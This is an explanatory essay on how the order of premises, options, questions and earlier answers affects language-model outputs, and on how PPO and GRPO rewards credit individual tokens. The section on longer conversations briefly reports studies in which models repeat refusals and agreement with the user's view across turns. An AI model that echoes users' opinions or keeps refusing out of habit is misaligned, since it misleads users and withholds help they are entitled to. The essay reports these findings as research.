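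Zhou and colleagues attribute the order effect to a tendency to mention things in the same order as the prompt. To measure this tendency, they gave 12 models 300 unsolvable problems full of nonsense words and compared the order of those words in the prompt and in the response. Their score is the number of edits needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer one, so a higher score means the response follows the prompt's order less closely. Mixtral scored 0.425 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.758. Higher scores correlated with better public rankings in coding (0.87) and mathematics (0.85).

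Repetition can raise this score even when the order doesn't change. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that turning "abc" into "aabbcc" scores 0.5. Repeating each word four times in the same way would give 0.75, close to DeepSeek-R1's score. Reasoning models write longer responses and return to the same terms, so repetition could account for some of the correlation.

Asking models to reorder the facts themselves gave mixed results. When Zhou and colleagues had models list the facts in the order the solution uses them before solving competition problems, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 38.9% to 42.6%, Mixtral fell from 29.6% to 24.1%, and Gemma-3 stayed at 59.3%. They suggest that the original order has already shaped the model's representations by the time it lists the facts. Reordering the prompt before the model reads it avoids that problem. *Premises Reordering in Forward Chaining Improves LLM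 Symbolic Reasoning* describes a system that puts premises in proof order, has a model translate them into formal logic, and leaves the deduction to a separate program. It outperformed comparable systems on three tests. The paper attributes this partly to better translation, so order may affect how well a model interprets premises as well as how it reasons from them.

The order of a model's reasoning steps seems to matter much less once it has finished reasoning. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) reports that shuffling the lines of finished reasoning made no difference to the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 on a set of hard science questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 89.67% on the 2025 AIME problems even with every word shuffled. Finished reasoning already contains results, so the model only has to pick them out, which is far easier than deriving them from shuffled premises.

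### Logic problems for reasoning models

Reasoning models still show order effects on hard enough logic problems. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) gave four reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-120B, lists of statements such as "either Ann is on the Blue team or Bob is on the Red team". The models had to decide whether all the statements in a list could be true together and, if so, give an arrangement that worked. Each model received each list in the order a program had generated it and in a random order.

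Order had a statistically significant effect in all four problem families. The models did better with the generated order in three of them, but shuffling helped in the fourth, where many statements forced two things to match. Es-sebbani and colleagues think that placing related statements side by side led the models to commit early to a wrong structure.

However, moving a single important statement had no significant effect in the family of problems where that statement linked two otherwise separate groups of statements. This may be because the models often began their reasoning by restating the problem as an unordered set of constraints. Restating it well discards the order of the prompt, but restating a long list takes many tokens and can introduce mistakes, which may be why it doesn't always work.

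### More reasoning on the same problem

The clearest test of longer reasoning is in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which gives GPT-5.4 the same problems at several levels of reasoning effort. Each prompt describes a line of people with statements like "Amy is in front of Bob", and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A second version shuffles the statements and rewords some of them, for example as "Bob is behind Amy". The table shows how often the model's answers to the two versions agreed for lines of 4 to 1,024 people, and its accuracy on each version for lines of 2,048.

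| Reasoning effort | Agreement, 4–1,024 people (%) | Accuracy on first version, 2,048 people (%) | Accuracy on second version, 2,048 people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| Low | 96.0 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
| Medium | 98.4 | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| High | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 |

With up to 1,024 people, more reasoning almost eliminates the disagreement between the two versions and raises accuracy on the first from 77.1% to 99.9%. With 2,048 people, more reasoning widens the accuracy gap between the versions from half a point without reasoning to 29 points at high effort, because it helps a great deal with one version and hardly at all with the other.

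The rewording is more likely than the shuffling to have caused that divergence. As noted earlier, shuffling alone barely changed the accuracy of GPT models, although those models used little or no reasoning. The 2,048-person problems also presented the information differently from the shorter ones, so length may not be the only reason for the failures. Order also matters less in this task than in Chen and colleagues' proofs, because a model doesn't have to follow the whole chain. Whoever stands at the front appears in only one statement, which is enough to answer the question.

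Longer reasoning can also reach the token limit before the model finishes its response. Qwen3.5-27B, with a limit of 24,000 tokens, gave the same answer to both versions in 99.9% of the pairs where it finished both. If unfinished responses count as disagreements, the figure drops to 75.4%. A user who gets an answer from one version and nothing from the other would reasonably call that inconsistent.

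### Options, documents and preferences

For multiple-choice questions with a correct answer, reasoning usually makes the position of the options matter less. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the correct answer first in every question of a large general-knowledge test, then second, third and fourth. They measured the difference between a model's scores at its best and worst positions. Adding "Let's think step by step" reduced this difference from 15.3 to 5.1 points in the smallest Qwen3 model and from 8.1 to 1.5 in DeepSeek-V4. The difference shrank in six of the eight models, stayed at 3.6 points in GPT-5.2, and rose from 1.6 to 3.4 in DeepSeek-V3.2.

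Step-by-step prompting was less reliable in other languages. With it, the difference was still 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 29.5 for Qwen3-32B in Arabic. Li and colleagues describe models with a thinking mode, which reason at length before answering, as "nearly immune" to position. Their evidence comes from two DeepSeek models, and DeepSeek-V4 had little position bias even with its thinking mode off.

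They found a similar benefit when only one of 20 documents in the prompt held the answer. In thinking mode, the DeepSeek models' accuracy varied less with the position of that document. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without. In about two-thirds of them, thinking had helped the model compare conflicting documents or identify the most relevant one. Reasoning tokens make this kind of matching between question and premise possible. The benefit may not extend to reasoning tasks buried in very long prompts. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, argue that tests of reasoning seldom control where the task appears in the prompt, and so can't isolate weaknesses that grow with the prompt's length.

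When a question has no correct answer, reasoning can make position matter more. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four small models on choices that reveal attitudes to risk, with and without an explanation before the choice. With the explanation, the estimated position bias grew from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2. It also grew in Ministral 3, and in Qwen 3 it reversed direction and became larger, from 0.31 to −1.14. The models' choices also generally became more deterministic, which may explain part of the increase.

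A premise can correct a model that leans towards the wrong factual answer, but nothing in the prompt can correct a preference. The model may write a justification for whichever option it already favoured. Consistent with this, *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reasoning models judging other models' answers tend to favour the last option, and that order affects them less on factual questions than on questions of preference.

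Comparing a model's long responses with its short ones may also fail to isolate the effect of length, because long responses may be more common on questions where the model's first guess is unreliable. Position might sway the model more on those questions however long it reasoned. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) compared the answers that reasoning models gave immediately with those they reached by reasoning, and found that the reasoning was longer when the two differed more. On a task of counting characters in Chinese text, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 736 tokens on the half of the questions with the larger differences and 557 on the other half. Setting the level of effort in advance, as in the GPT-5.4 test, avoids this problem, but that test varied wording along with order.

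## Does an earlier question change the answer to a later one?

In the 1997 Gallup poll from the first section, half of the 1,002 respondents judged Bill Clinton's honesty first and the other half judged Al Gore's first. When the two men are compared using only the answers to the first question, 68% judged Gore honest and 50% judged Clinton honest, but this 18-point gap fell to 3 points (60% to 57%) in the answers to the second question. The survey researcher David Moore called this a consistency effect, because the difference shrinks when people can compare the two men (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013, *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*).

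Order affects other pairs of questions differently. One poll asked whether many or only a few white people dislike black people, and whether many or only a few black people dislike white people. *Are Quantum Models for Order Effects Quantum?* (2017) reports that the figure for each question was higher when it was asked second. In another poll, with a different pair of questions, asking a question second lowered its figure.

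Survey researchers explain these effects in several ways. The first question can prompt a comparison, sometimes just by naming someone. A Gallup analyst suggested that people asked to judge the Clinton administration's responsibility for terrorist attacks immediately think of George W. Bush's, even if the pollster hasn't mentioned Bush yet. People may also want their answers to be consistent. *Do Surveys Provide Representative or Whimsical Assessments of the Economy* found that in a December 1997 Hungarian survey, people who had just stated their political preferences tended to describe the economy in a way that matched them. An earlier question can also bring something to mind. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites a December 2008 poll in which 88% of Americans who had just rated President Bush's performance were dissatisfied with the way things were going, compared with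 78% of those who hadn't.

Some of these changes are reasonable, because an earlier question can settle what a later one means. CBS News describes an example from 1998. Gallup normally included Clinton in a list of people in the news and asked for an opinion of each. After his speech admitting responsibility, it asked for an opinion of Clinton "as a person", right after a question about how he was doing his job. People who had just rated his work would naturally take the next question to be about his character alone.

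Changing an opinion just to match an earlier answer is harder to defend. The 2008 result is somewhere in between. The president's performance is relevant to how the country is doing, so people who thought about it weren't making a mistake. But a pollster can't say whether 78% or 88% is the true level of dissatisfaction.

The same distinction applies to models. If a user asks a model whether today is Sunday and then whether the library is open, the second answer should depend on the first. But if the prompt gives the opening hours, first asking for an opinion of the library's café should not change the model's answer about them.

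### Copying the first answer

In a conversation, the model's first answer stays in the prompt when the second question arrives. Let question A be "Should the village library open on Sundays?" and question B be "Should it open on public holidays?" If B comes second, the probability of "yes" to B is:

p(yes to A) × p(yes to B | A, "yes") + p(no to A) × p(yes to B | A, "no")

The order effect on B is this total minus the probability of "yes" when B comes first. It can be nonzero because the model's answer to A influences its answer to B, or because question A itself influences that answer, regardless of how the model answered A.

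Kang analyses a simple model of the first possibility. With probability *r*, the second answer copies the first. Otherwise, it is the answer the language model would have given without an earlier question. Suppose *r* is 0.3, and "yes" has a probability of 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B when each comes first. When B comes second, its probability of "yes" is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52. When A comes second, its probability of "yes" is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.68.

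| Question | p(yes) when asked first | p(yes) when asked second |
|---|---|---|
| A: Sundays | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| B: public holidays | 0.40 | 0.52 |

In this repetition model, the less popular option always gains *r* times the difference between the two, and the more popular one loses the same amount. The Clinton–Gore poll looks similar. Clinton gained 7 points and Gore lost 8, from a difference of 18 points, so *r* would be about 0.4.

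But the repetition model describes people in general poorly. With *r* at 0.4, it predicts that about 30% of respondents would call one man honest and the other not, but only about 22% did. Many people presumably trust or distrust both men for reasons unrelated to question order, such as party loyalty. The model also can't explain polls in which both figures rise or both fall. It predicts larger order effects for pairs with larger differences, but Kang cites an analysis of human surveys that found a correlation of only 0.04 between the size of the difference and the size of the order effect.

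### The QQ equality

A more reliable pattern in human surveys is that the share of people who say "yes" to one of two questions and "no" to the other stays about the same when pollsters swap the order of the questions. This is called the QQ equality, short for "quantum question". Order effects can still be large, because people can move from "no" to both questions to "yes" to both without changing the share of split answers.

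The Clinton–Gore poll is an example. SADO's *Quantum Theory Predicts Answers in Surveys* (2014) reports that 49% called both men honest when Clinton came first and 56% did when Gore came first, while the share who called neither honest fell from 28% to 21%. The two changes cancel out, so the share who called only one of them honest was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%. Inside Science reports that this equality held for back-to-back questions in 70 surveys, 66 of them by the Pew Research Center, and in two experiments.

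Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from the mathematics that physicists use for quantum measurements, without claiming that the brain is a quantum device. They represent a person's beliefs as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction. The closer the arrow points to "yes", the more likely that answer is. Answering a question turns the arrow to the direction of the answer, and the person judges the next question from there. In their invented example, Clinton has a 70% chance of a "yes" and Gore 96% when each comes first. The directions for the two men are 45 degrees apart, so after any answer about one man, the chance of a "yes" about the other is 50%. The order changes the chance of a "yes" for each man, but the chance of a "yes" for one and a "no" for the other is 50% in either order.

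Plain copying also produces this equality, so the equality doesn't show that people think like this. In the library example, the probability of split answers is 0.392 in both orders. Kang proves that the equality holds in the repetition model for every value of *r* below 1 and every pair of starting probabilities. The equality fails if the model is more likely to copy one answer than the other. If it copied "yes" half of the time and "no" a tenth of the time, 31% of answers would be split with A first and 47% with B first.

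The known exception to the equality in people is a poll about the baseball players Pete Rose and Joe Jackson. The usual explanation is that the pollsters gave background information before each question, so that information, and not only the earlier answer, changed people's beliefs. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that the background could count as part of each question. The poll would then consist of two longer questions asked back to back, and the equality should still hold.

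### A test on a language model

Kang tested whether the equality holds for a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with thinking mode off. Of the 18 question pairs in the test, ten came from old surveys, three were old pairs with new names, such as Tony Blair and Gordon Brown in place of Clinton and Gore, and five were new. In one new pair, the model decides whether to interview a job applicant with a two-year gap in employment and whether to interview another who has changed jobs five times in six years.

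Sampling thousands of conversations would show how often each combination of answers occurs, but it would say little about rare ones. Kang's procedure covers every combination:

1. Ask the first question and record the probability of each answer.
2. Make two copies of the conversation, and insert a different answer in each as the model's own reply.
3. Ask the second question in both copies and record the probabilities again.
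4. Weight each copy by the probability of its first answer, and add the results.
5. Repeat with the questions in the opposite order.

The table compares five of the pairs with the human poll. The middle columns show how much the probability of "yes" (or "favour") changes when a question moves from first to second place. The last column shows how much the share of split answers differs between the two orders. This difference is zero if the QQ equality holds exactly.

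| Pair (A / B) | Change in A | Change in B | Difference in split answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton / Gore, people | +0.07 | −0.08 | 0.004 |
| Clinton / Gore, model | −0.280 | +0.462 | 0.182 |
| Blair / Brown, model | +0.493 | −0.311 | 0.182 |
| Affirmative action for racial minorities / for women, model | +0.005 | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| Two job applicants, model | 0.000 | −0.562 | 0.562 |
| Another new pair, model | +0.378 | +0.991 | 0.614 |

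The order effects range from almost none to almost complete reversal. The model's answers about Clinton and Gore shift in the opposite directions to people's, and these shifts change direction when the names are Blair and Brown. With a tolerance of 0.02, the QQ equality fails for 13 of the 18 pairs.

A model can pass the test and still be sensitive to order. For one of the old survey pairs, in one order, the model answered "yes" to both questions with probability 0.387 and "no" to both the rest of the time. In the other order, it always answered "no" to both. It never gave a split answer in either order, so the equality held exactly, even though changing the order shifted the probability of "yes" by 0.387 for each question.

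### Why these probabilities aren't survey results

When 57% of respondents call Clinton honest, the figure reflects disagreement between people, whereas a model's probability of 0.57 describes how often a single model would say "yes" if it answered repeatedly. Researchers who treat such probabilities as survey results need them at least to vary in a similar way, and Kang found that they mostly didn't. For 17 of the 18 pairs, more than half of the recorded probabilities put over 99% on one answer. Asking the model to answer as an average American respondent from the year of the original survey barely helped, as seven of the eight pairs tested this way still had near-certain answers. For one pair, this instruction raised the combined size of the two order effects from 0.01 to 1.00.

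The labels were also a problem. For 13 pairs, the model replied with a letter, and Kang ran each pair twice, swapping which letter stood for which answer. For four of these pairs, the swap alone decided whether the QQ equality held. The 0.387 in the pair described above is an average of about 0.68 with one assignment of letters and 0.09 with the other, so it doesn't describe the model's behaviour under either. For Clinton and Gore, the difference in split answers was −0.56 with one assignment and +0.92 with the other, and these mostly cancelled out in the average.

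Kang's checks make a simple software error unlikely. The model gave the two letters almost all of the probability, and its sampled answers matched the recorded figures for the pairs Kang checked. Instruction tuning might encourage firm answers, or the model might have strong preferences on these questions, but testing a single model can't show which. The results show that order changes some of this model's answers, but not what share of a population would change its mind, and they reveal little about how the first answer influences the second.

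Near-certainty can also hide the influence of an earlier answer. A common measure of its strength is the change in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p(yes)/p(no). Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but raises 99.9% only to 99.99%. Lowering 99.9% to 0.1% requires subtracting almost 14. A near-certain model can therefore appear to ignore an earlier answer until the influence is strong enough to reverse its reply.

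### Does a "yes" lead to another "yes"?

Armstrong measured changes in log-odds, which can reveal an influence on near-certain answers. The experiment covered 22 open models and 3,600 ordered pairs of questions about 120 subjects, such as chess. As in the example from the first section, Armstrong inserted a "yes" or a "no" as the model's previous reply and compared its answers to the next question. Kang's model was not unusually certain. Among the 19 instruction-tuned models, about two-thirds of the second questions had an answer with 99% probability when asked alone.

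An earlier "yes" made the next "yes" more likely for every pair in the smallest Qwen3 model, as it would if models mainly copied themselves. It did so for only 19% of pairs in Llama 3.1 8B and 12% in the model that Kang used. For the remaining pairs, it made "yes" less likely, which the repetition model can't produce. This can be reasonable, since a model that has called chess a sport has some reason to deny that chess is mainly a hobby.

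The meaning of the questions can't be the whole explanation, though. The 12% comes from prompts with an instruction to answer as a survey respondent. When Armstrong instead told the same model that it was a helpful assistant, the figure rose to 81%. The questions and inserted answers were the same, so the instruction alone changed the direction of the influence for most pairs.

The influence seems to depend on one feature of each model's representations. Representations after the model has said "yes" differ from those after it has said "no" along a direction that is similar across subjects. When Armstrong removed this direction from a range of layers, at most 17% of the influence remained in any model. The intervention isn't a ready-made fix, because even its least harmful form changed more than 10% of the answers to questions asked alone in three of the 19 instruction-tuned models.

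These results measure the effect of the earlier answer, which is only part of a question-order effect. Both versions of each conversation contain the first question, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of asking it. A model that is certain of its first answer would also never give the other answer, so its order effect is the difference between its answer to the second question alone and its answer after the first question and the one reply it would give.

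### Questionnaires

Researchers increasingly use models to imitate survey respondents, and averaging over question orders can make the imitation look more accurate than it is. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight open models with 843 Americans who had rated their support for affordable housing on a four-point scale. Each respondent considered a project two miles from home and one an eighth of a mile away, in random order. Moving the project closer reduced support by 0.285 points more among home owners than among renters. Qwen 2.5 14B produced a similar difference of 0.242 points.

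However, Qwen's figure differed by 0.367 between the two orders. Half of its sessions used each order, so the average of 0.242 implies an extra drop of about 0.43 points when the distant project came first and about 0.06 when the nearby one did. Neither is close to the human average. In people, the order made a difference of 0.036, which could easily be chance, though the estimate is uncertain enough that a moderate effect remains possible. Cai and colleagues didn't test directly whether the models were more sensitive to order than people.

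Randomising the order of questions in a long survey may make a model's answers slightly more accurate on average. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini answered a media survey as 1,144 invented Koreans. Its average error against the real survey was 16.8 percentage points in a fixed order and 14.8 in a random order. The answers to some individual questions changed by about as much as the average error. But Gemini still overestimated the use of generative AI and subscriptions, and underestimated the use of short videos, so question order accounted for only a small part of the error.

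Other researchers deliberately let one answer influence the next. People's answers to related questions are correlated, and a model that answers each question in a separate prompt can't use its other answers to reproduce those correlations. The system in *SCBO* (2026) therefore groups related survey questions, sorts them from easy to hard, and has the model answer each group in one sequence.

Asking questions in one conversation can reduce another order effect, the influence of the order of the answer options. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a personality test with 120 statements, first in separate prompts and then in one conversation. They also presented the answer options in three different orders. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer under all three orders for 45% of the statements in separate prompts and for 91% in one conversation. Its earlier answers apparently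 served as examples for the later ones.

The order of the statements had little effect on the personality scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, but it shifted those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, especially when statements about the same trait were grouped together. A further experiment suggests that Gemini and Llama are more influenced by their earlier answers. Sandhan and colleagues changed all of a model's earlier answers to "neither accurate nor inaccurate", an option the models normally chose only two or three times in the whole test. The two GPT models then chose it 30 to 35 times, while Gemini and Llama chose it every time. These are older models, and more than a hundred identical answers influence a model far more than one earlier reply does.

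### Longer conversations

A model can copy a type of behaviour as well as a particular answer. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) had models answer a series of related questions and recorded whether each response contained a factual error, a refusal, or agreement with the user's view. For each behaviour, they added the probability that a response shows it if the previous one did and the probability that a response lacks it if the previous one did not show it. The sum is 1 if the previous response makes no difference. In the repetition model it is 1 + *r*, so it roughly measures copying.

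The sums averaged 1.31 for three open models, equivalent to an *r* of 0.31. Refusals persisted most, at 1.57 and 1.59 on two sets of questions, and factual errors least, at 1.12 and 1.13. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers didn't test on refusals, the sums ranged from 0.99 to 1.40.

These figures probably overstate the influence of the earlier response. Simhi and colleagues grouped similar questions together, and a model that gets one obscure question wrong is likely to get a similar one wrong anyway. The persistence weakened when they shuffled the questions, which fits either explanation. In a better-controlled test on Llama 3.1, they compared responses to the same question after different earlier behaviour. The sums were then between 1.03 and 1.20, equivalent to an *r* of 0.03 to 0.20, so the earlier response still mattered, but less than the first set of figures suggests.

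## What does a reward for the whole response teach a model?

Within a single response, as in a conversation, each token influences the ones that follow. Imitation tuning and reward tuning treat this influence differently, and the difference is easiest to see with one fixed prompt:

> The village library opens on Sundays from 10:30 to 12:45 and from 13:30 to 16:15. Can you tell me how long it is open on Sundays?

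The right answer is five hours. A model can give a number straight away ("Yes, it's open for five hours") or work it out first ("Let me check. The morning session lasts two and a quarter hours...").

### One score for every token

Let *x* be the prompt and *y* a response made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T. Let π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) be the probability that the model gives to token *t* after the prompt and the earlier tokens of the response. The probability of the whole response is the product of these probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

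log π(*y* | *x*) = Σₜ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎)

Imitation tuning raises this sum for each example response. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises a quantity fastest:

Imitation tuning: Σₜ ∇ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎)

When a model is trained on example responses, every token has the same weight, whatever comes after it. If half the examples open with "Yes" and half with "Let me check", the model learns to use each opening half the time, even if the responses that open with "Yes" are wrong more often.

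Reward tuning takes the same sum for one of the model's own responses and multiplies it by the advantage *A*(*y*), which is the response's reward minus a baseline:

Reward tuning: *A*(*y*) × Σₜ ∇ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎)

This is the policy gradient ("policy" is the usual word for a model's way of choosing actions). Training makes every token in the response more likely in its place if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a model trained to solve mathematics problems, treats imitation tuning and reward tuning as cases of one formula. The multiplier is always 1 in imitation tuning and depends on the reward in reward tuning.

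The formula comes from trying to raise the average reward, Σ π(*y* | *x*) *R*(*y*), summed over all possible responses. Since ∇π equals π × ∇ log π, the gradient of this average is the average of *R*(*y*) × ∇ log π(*y* | *x*) over the model's own responses. Subtracting a fixed baseline from *R* doesn't change the result on average, because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1 and so their gradients sum to zero. A good baseline makes the estimate less noisy.

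We could also treat each token as a separate action and credit it only with rewards that come after it. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, shows that this makes no difference when the only reward comes at the end, because every token comes before that reward.

### Where the baseline comes from

Two widely used methods differ mainly in how they set the baseline. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first, known as PPO, and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO trains a value function to predict the reward still to come from any point. The baseline for a token is the prediction just before that token, so it can change during the response. PPO also limits each update. With a limit of 0.2, for example, raising a token's probability beyond 1.2 times what it was when the model generated the response does not further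 improve the training objective.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used PPO to train a model to summarize Reddit posts. Their reward model scored only complete summaries, and they did not discount rewards that arrived many tokens later. They also subtracted a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those it had before reward tuning. The penalty stops the model from drifting towards text unlike anything the reward model was trained on.

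The other method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), does not use a value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. It subtracts this baseline from each response's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token in that response. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, used 64 responses per question. It gives two reasons for dropping the value function. The function is usually about as large as the model being trained, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score.

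GRPO learns only from differences in reward between the responses in a group. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that if the responses are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty has any effect.

### How training can favour reasoning first

Suppose the model opens half of its responses to the library prompt with "Yes" and half with "Let me check". It gives the right number 60% of the time after "Yes" and 90% of the time after "Let me check" (these figures are invented). A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the average reward is 0.75. With that average as the baseline, right responses have an advantage of +0.25 and wrong ones an advantage of −0.75.

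| Opening | Share right | Share wrong | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 60% | 40% | 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.75 = −0.15 |
| "Let me check" | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.75 = +0.15 |

Training therefore makes "Let me check" more likely and "Yes" less likely. Nobody has scored the openings themselves, but each gets credit for the answers that tend to follow it. A whole-response reward can thus change whether a model reasons before or after it answers.

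The baseline changes as the model changes. Once the model begins 90% of its responses with "Let me check", the average reward is 0.87. The average advantage is then only +0.03 for "Let me check" and −0.27 for "Yes", which the model now rarely produces.

An accurate value function would give the same averages, calculated differently. It would predict a reward of 0.75 before the first word, 0.60 after "Yes" and 0.90 after "Let me check". In a right response that opens with "Yes", the opening still has an advantage of +0.25, but the next token has an advantage of +0.40, because the baseline has fallen to 0.60. PPO can also be set to credit each token only with the change in the prediction. "Yes" then has an advantage of −0.15, whether or not the answer is right.

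The result depends on what the model currently does after each opening. If other training raised its accuracy after "Yes" to 95%, the same calculation would favour "Yes". The model also has to try both openings, because reward tuning can't raise the probability of a response the model never generates.

In *Thinkless*, Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to make almost exactly this choice. The first token of each response selects either a short answer or long reasoning. A wrong answer scores −1, a right short answer scores 1, and a right answer after long reasoning scores slightly less than 1, to discourage unnecessary reasoning. With the accuracies in the library example, the average score would be 0.2 for a short answer and 0.8 for reasoning first, before the deduction for long reasoning. The deduction would have to exceed two-thirds of a point to make short answers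 the better choice. If the model were right 95% of the time with a short answer and 97% with reasoning, a deduction of about 0.04 would be enough.

After training, the model used long reasoning on 13% of the problems in a school arithmetic test, 52% of those in a harder test and all of those from the 2024 AIME competition. On the arithmetic test, it got 84.2% right using an average of 624 tokens. The original model, which always reasoned at length, got 83.5% right using 1,919. On the harder test, the trained model also used fewer tokens, but its accuracy was 81.8%, down from the original model's 86.1%.

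Ordinary GRPO didn't handle this choice well. One token selects the type of response, but it shares the update with hundreds or thousands of others. GRPO also divides by the length of the response, so the choice of long reasoning has an especially small weight. Fang and colleagues report that early in training, the model could collapse into always using one type. They solved this by giving the first token its own fixed weight. The average advantages in the table show the direction training should take, but a single opening token may have too little weight to move the model that way reliably.

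### Short-sighted and whole-response training

Stiennon and colleagues argued that imitation is a poor match for what people want from a summary because it doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as slightly worse synonyms. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *on learning to summarize* (2020), agreed that these problems were real but doubted that solving them required a reward for the whole response. Someone who reads "Paris, the capital of Canada" in a factual text wants the word "Canada" to be less likely at that point. A single score for the whole response doesn't identify that word, so the error has to be located during training. It would be simpler, nostalgebraist suggested, to let people mark good and bad tokens directly.

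A commenter replied that this was the same method with a horizon of 1. The horizon is the number of steps over which training can assign credit, and the commenter took it to be the length of the summary in the original method. nostalgebraist answered that shortening the horizon makes sense only if there are rewards before the end. With a single reward at the end, a horizon of 1 would give a "dumb policy that equals the initial LM until the very last token", and that last token would get all the credit. The commenter agreed, and it turned out they had mostly disagreed about the meaning of "horizon".

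In the library example, a horizon of 1 with only a final reward would leave the two openings at 50% each. Marking individual tokens would work well for "Canada", which is wrong whatever follows it. It would work less well for the openings, because neither "Yes" nor "Let me check" is a mistake. One is better only because of what the model tends to write next, which an annotator couldn't tell from the opening alone.

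A language model can look ahead when it chooses a token even without reward tuning. To predict the next word in "The animal in the cage is", a base model needs some idea of whether "tiger" or "orangutan" is coming, because "tiger" takes "a" and "orangutan" takes "an". But this helps it predict the next token, and next-token training never rewards a worse prediction now for the sake of a better one later. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the best prediction for each token is also the best for the whole text. Reward tuning does allow this trade, because it can favour an unusual opening that leads to better answers.

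One proposed test asks a model to choose at random between two replies, labelled A and B, one harmless and the other offensive or false. The labels are neutral, so a model that avoids the label of the offensive or false reply might be anticipating the words that would follow. In a trial with over 1,000 such prompts, three of four early instruction-tuned models from OpenAI avoided that label noticeably more than the base models did. But both replies were in the prompt, so the models could have learned just to avoid a label next to unpleasant text. Most of the instruction-tuned models had also learned by imitating highly rated responses, so the trial was not a good test of reward tuning.

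A sharper version of the test compares prompts that require only the label with prompts that also require the model to repeat the whole reply. If the model avoids the label more strongly when it would have to repeat the offensive text, the later words seem to affect its choice. Critics objected that a good next-token predictor could behave the same way. If its prompt described an assistant that is never offensive, or if it had learned to imitate one, it would predict that such an assistant avoids openings that lead to offensive text.

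I think the objection is right about what these tests can show, because the model's behaviour would look the same whether or not it was planning ahead. Reward tuning accounts for later outcomes during training, so the model doesn't need to consider them again when it responds. It could open with "Let me check" only because training made those words more likely after questions about durations.

### Dividing the credit more finely

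A single score for a whole response is a noisy signal about each of its tokens. Suppose a group contains four responses with each opening, and the accuracies are 60% and 90% as before. In about 6% of such groups, the "Yes" responses will include more right answers by chance, and training will favour the less accurate opening. In another 20%, the two openings will tie and neither will gain. Training therefore needs many groups for the average advantages to outweigh this noise.

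Longer responses can make the noise worse. The policy gradient sums one term per token, and all the terms share the same advantage. Jang notes that if the terms tend to vary together, the variance of their sum can grow with the square of the length. A response of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs of terms. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on the problem, Zhang (2026) calls the shared advantage "a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter trajectories". A reasoning model may write 30,000 tokens about a hard problem, and a model that uses software tools can go through more than 100,000 in one task. If the tool-using model makes one early mistake, dozens of correct later steps get the same penalty.

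Researchers have tried several ways to divide the credit. One is to stop partway through a response, sample several continuations and compare their average rewards. Sampling ten continuations after "Yes" and ten after "Let me check" would directly estimate the difference between the openings, but it would require generating much more text. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a reward for each step of reasoning, crediting each token with the scores of the current and later steps. This did better than a single score for the final answer. Late tokens no longer get credit for steps that were already finished, though early tokens still get credit for what follows.

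*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses an existing reward model to score the response after every token, and rewards each token by how much it changes the score. In the paper's example, the question is whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, and the response opens with "Yes" and scores 0.8 overall. The usual method assigns the whole 0.8 to the end of the response and nothing to "Yes", even though that word probably affects the score most.

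But "Yes" does get credit under the usual method, because training without discounting credits each token with all later rewards. If we add up the changes from token *t* onwards, all the intermediate scores cancel out:

Credit for token *t* = *R*(*x*, *y*) − *R*(*x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎)

For the first token, this is the final score minus the score of the prompt alone, so the credit still covers the whole response. For later tokens, the score so far acts as a baseline, much like PPO's value function. Redistribution therefore doesn't change which responses are best. It can speed up learning if the partial scores are accurate, which isn't guaranteed for a reward model trained on complete responses.

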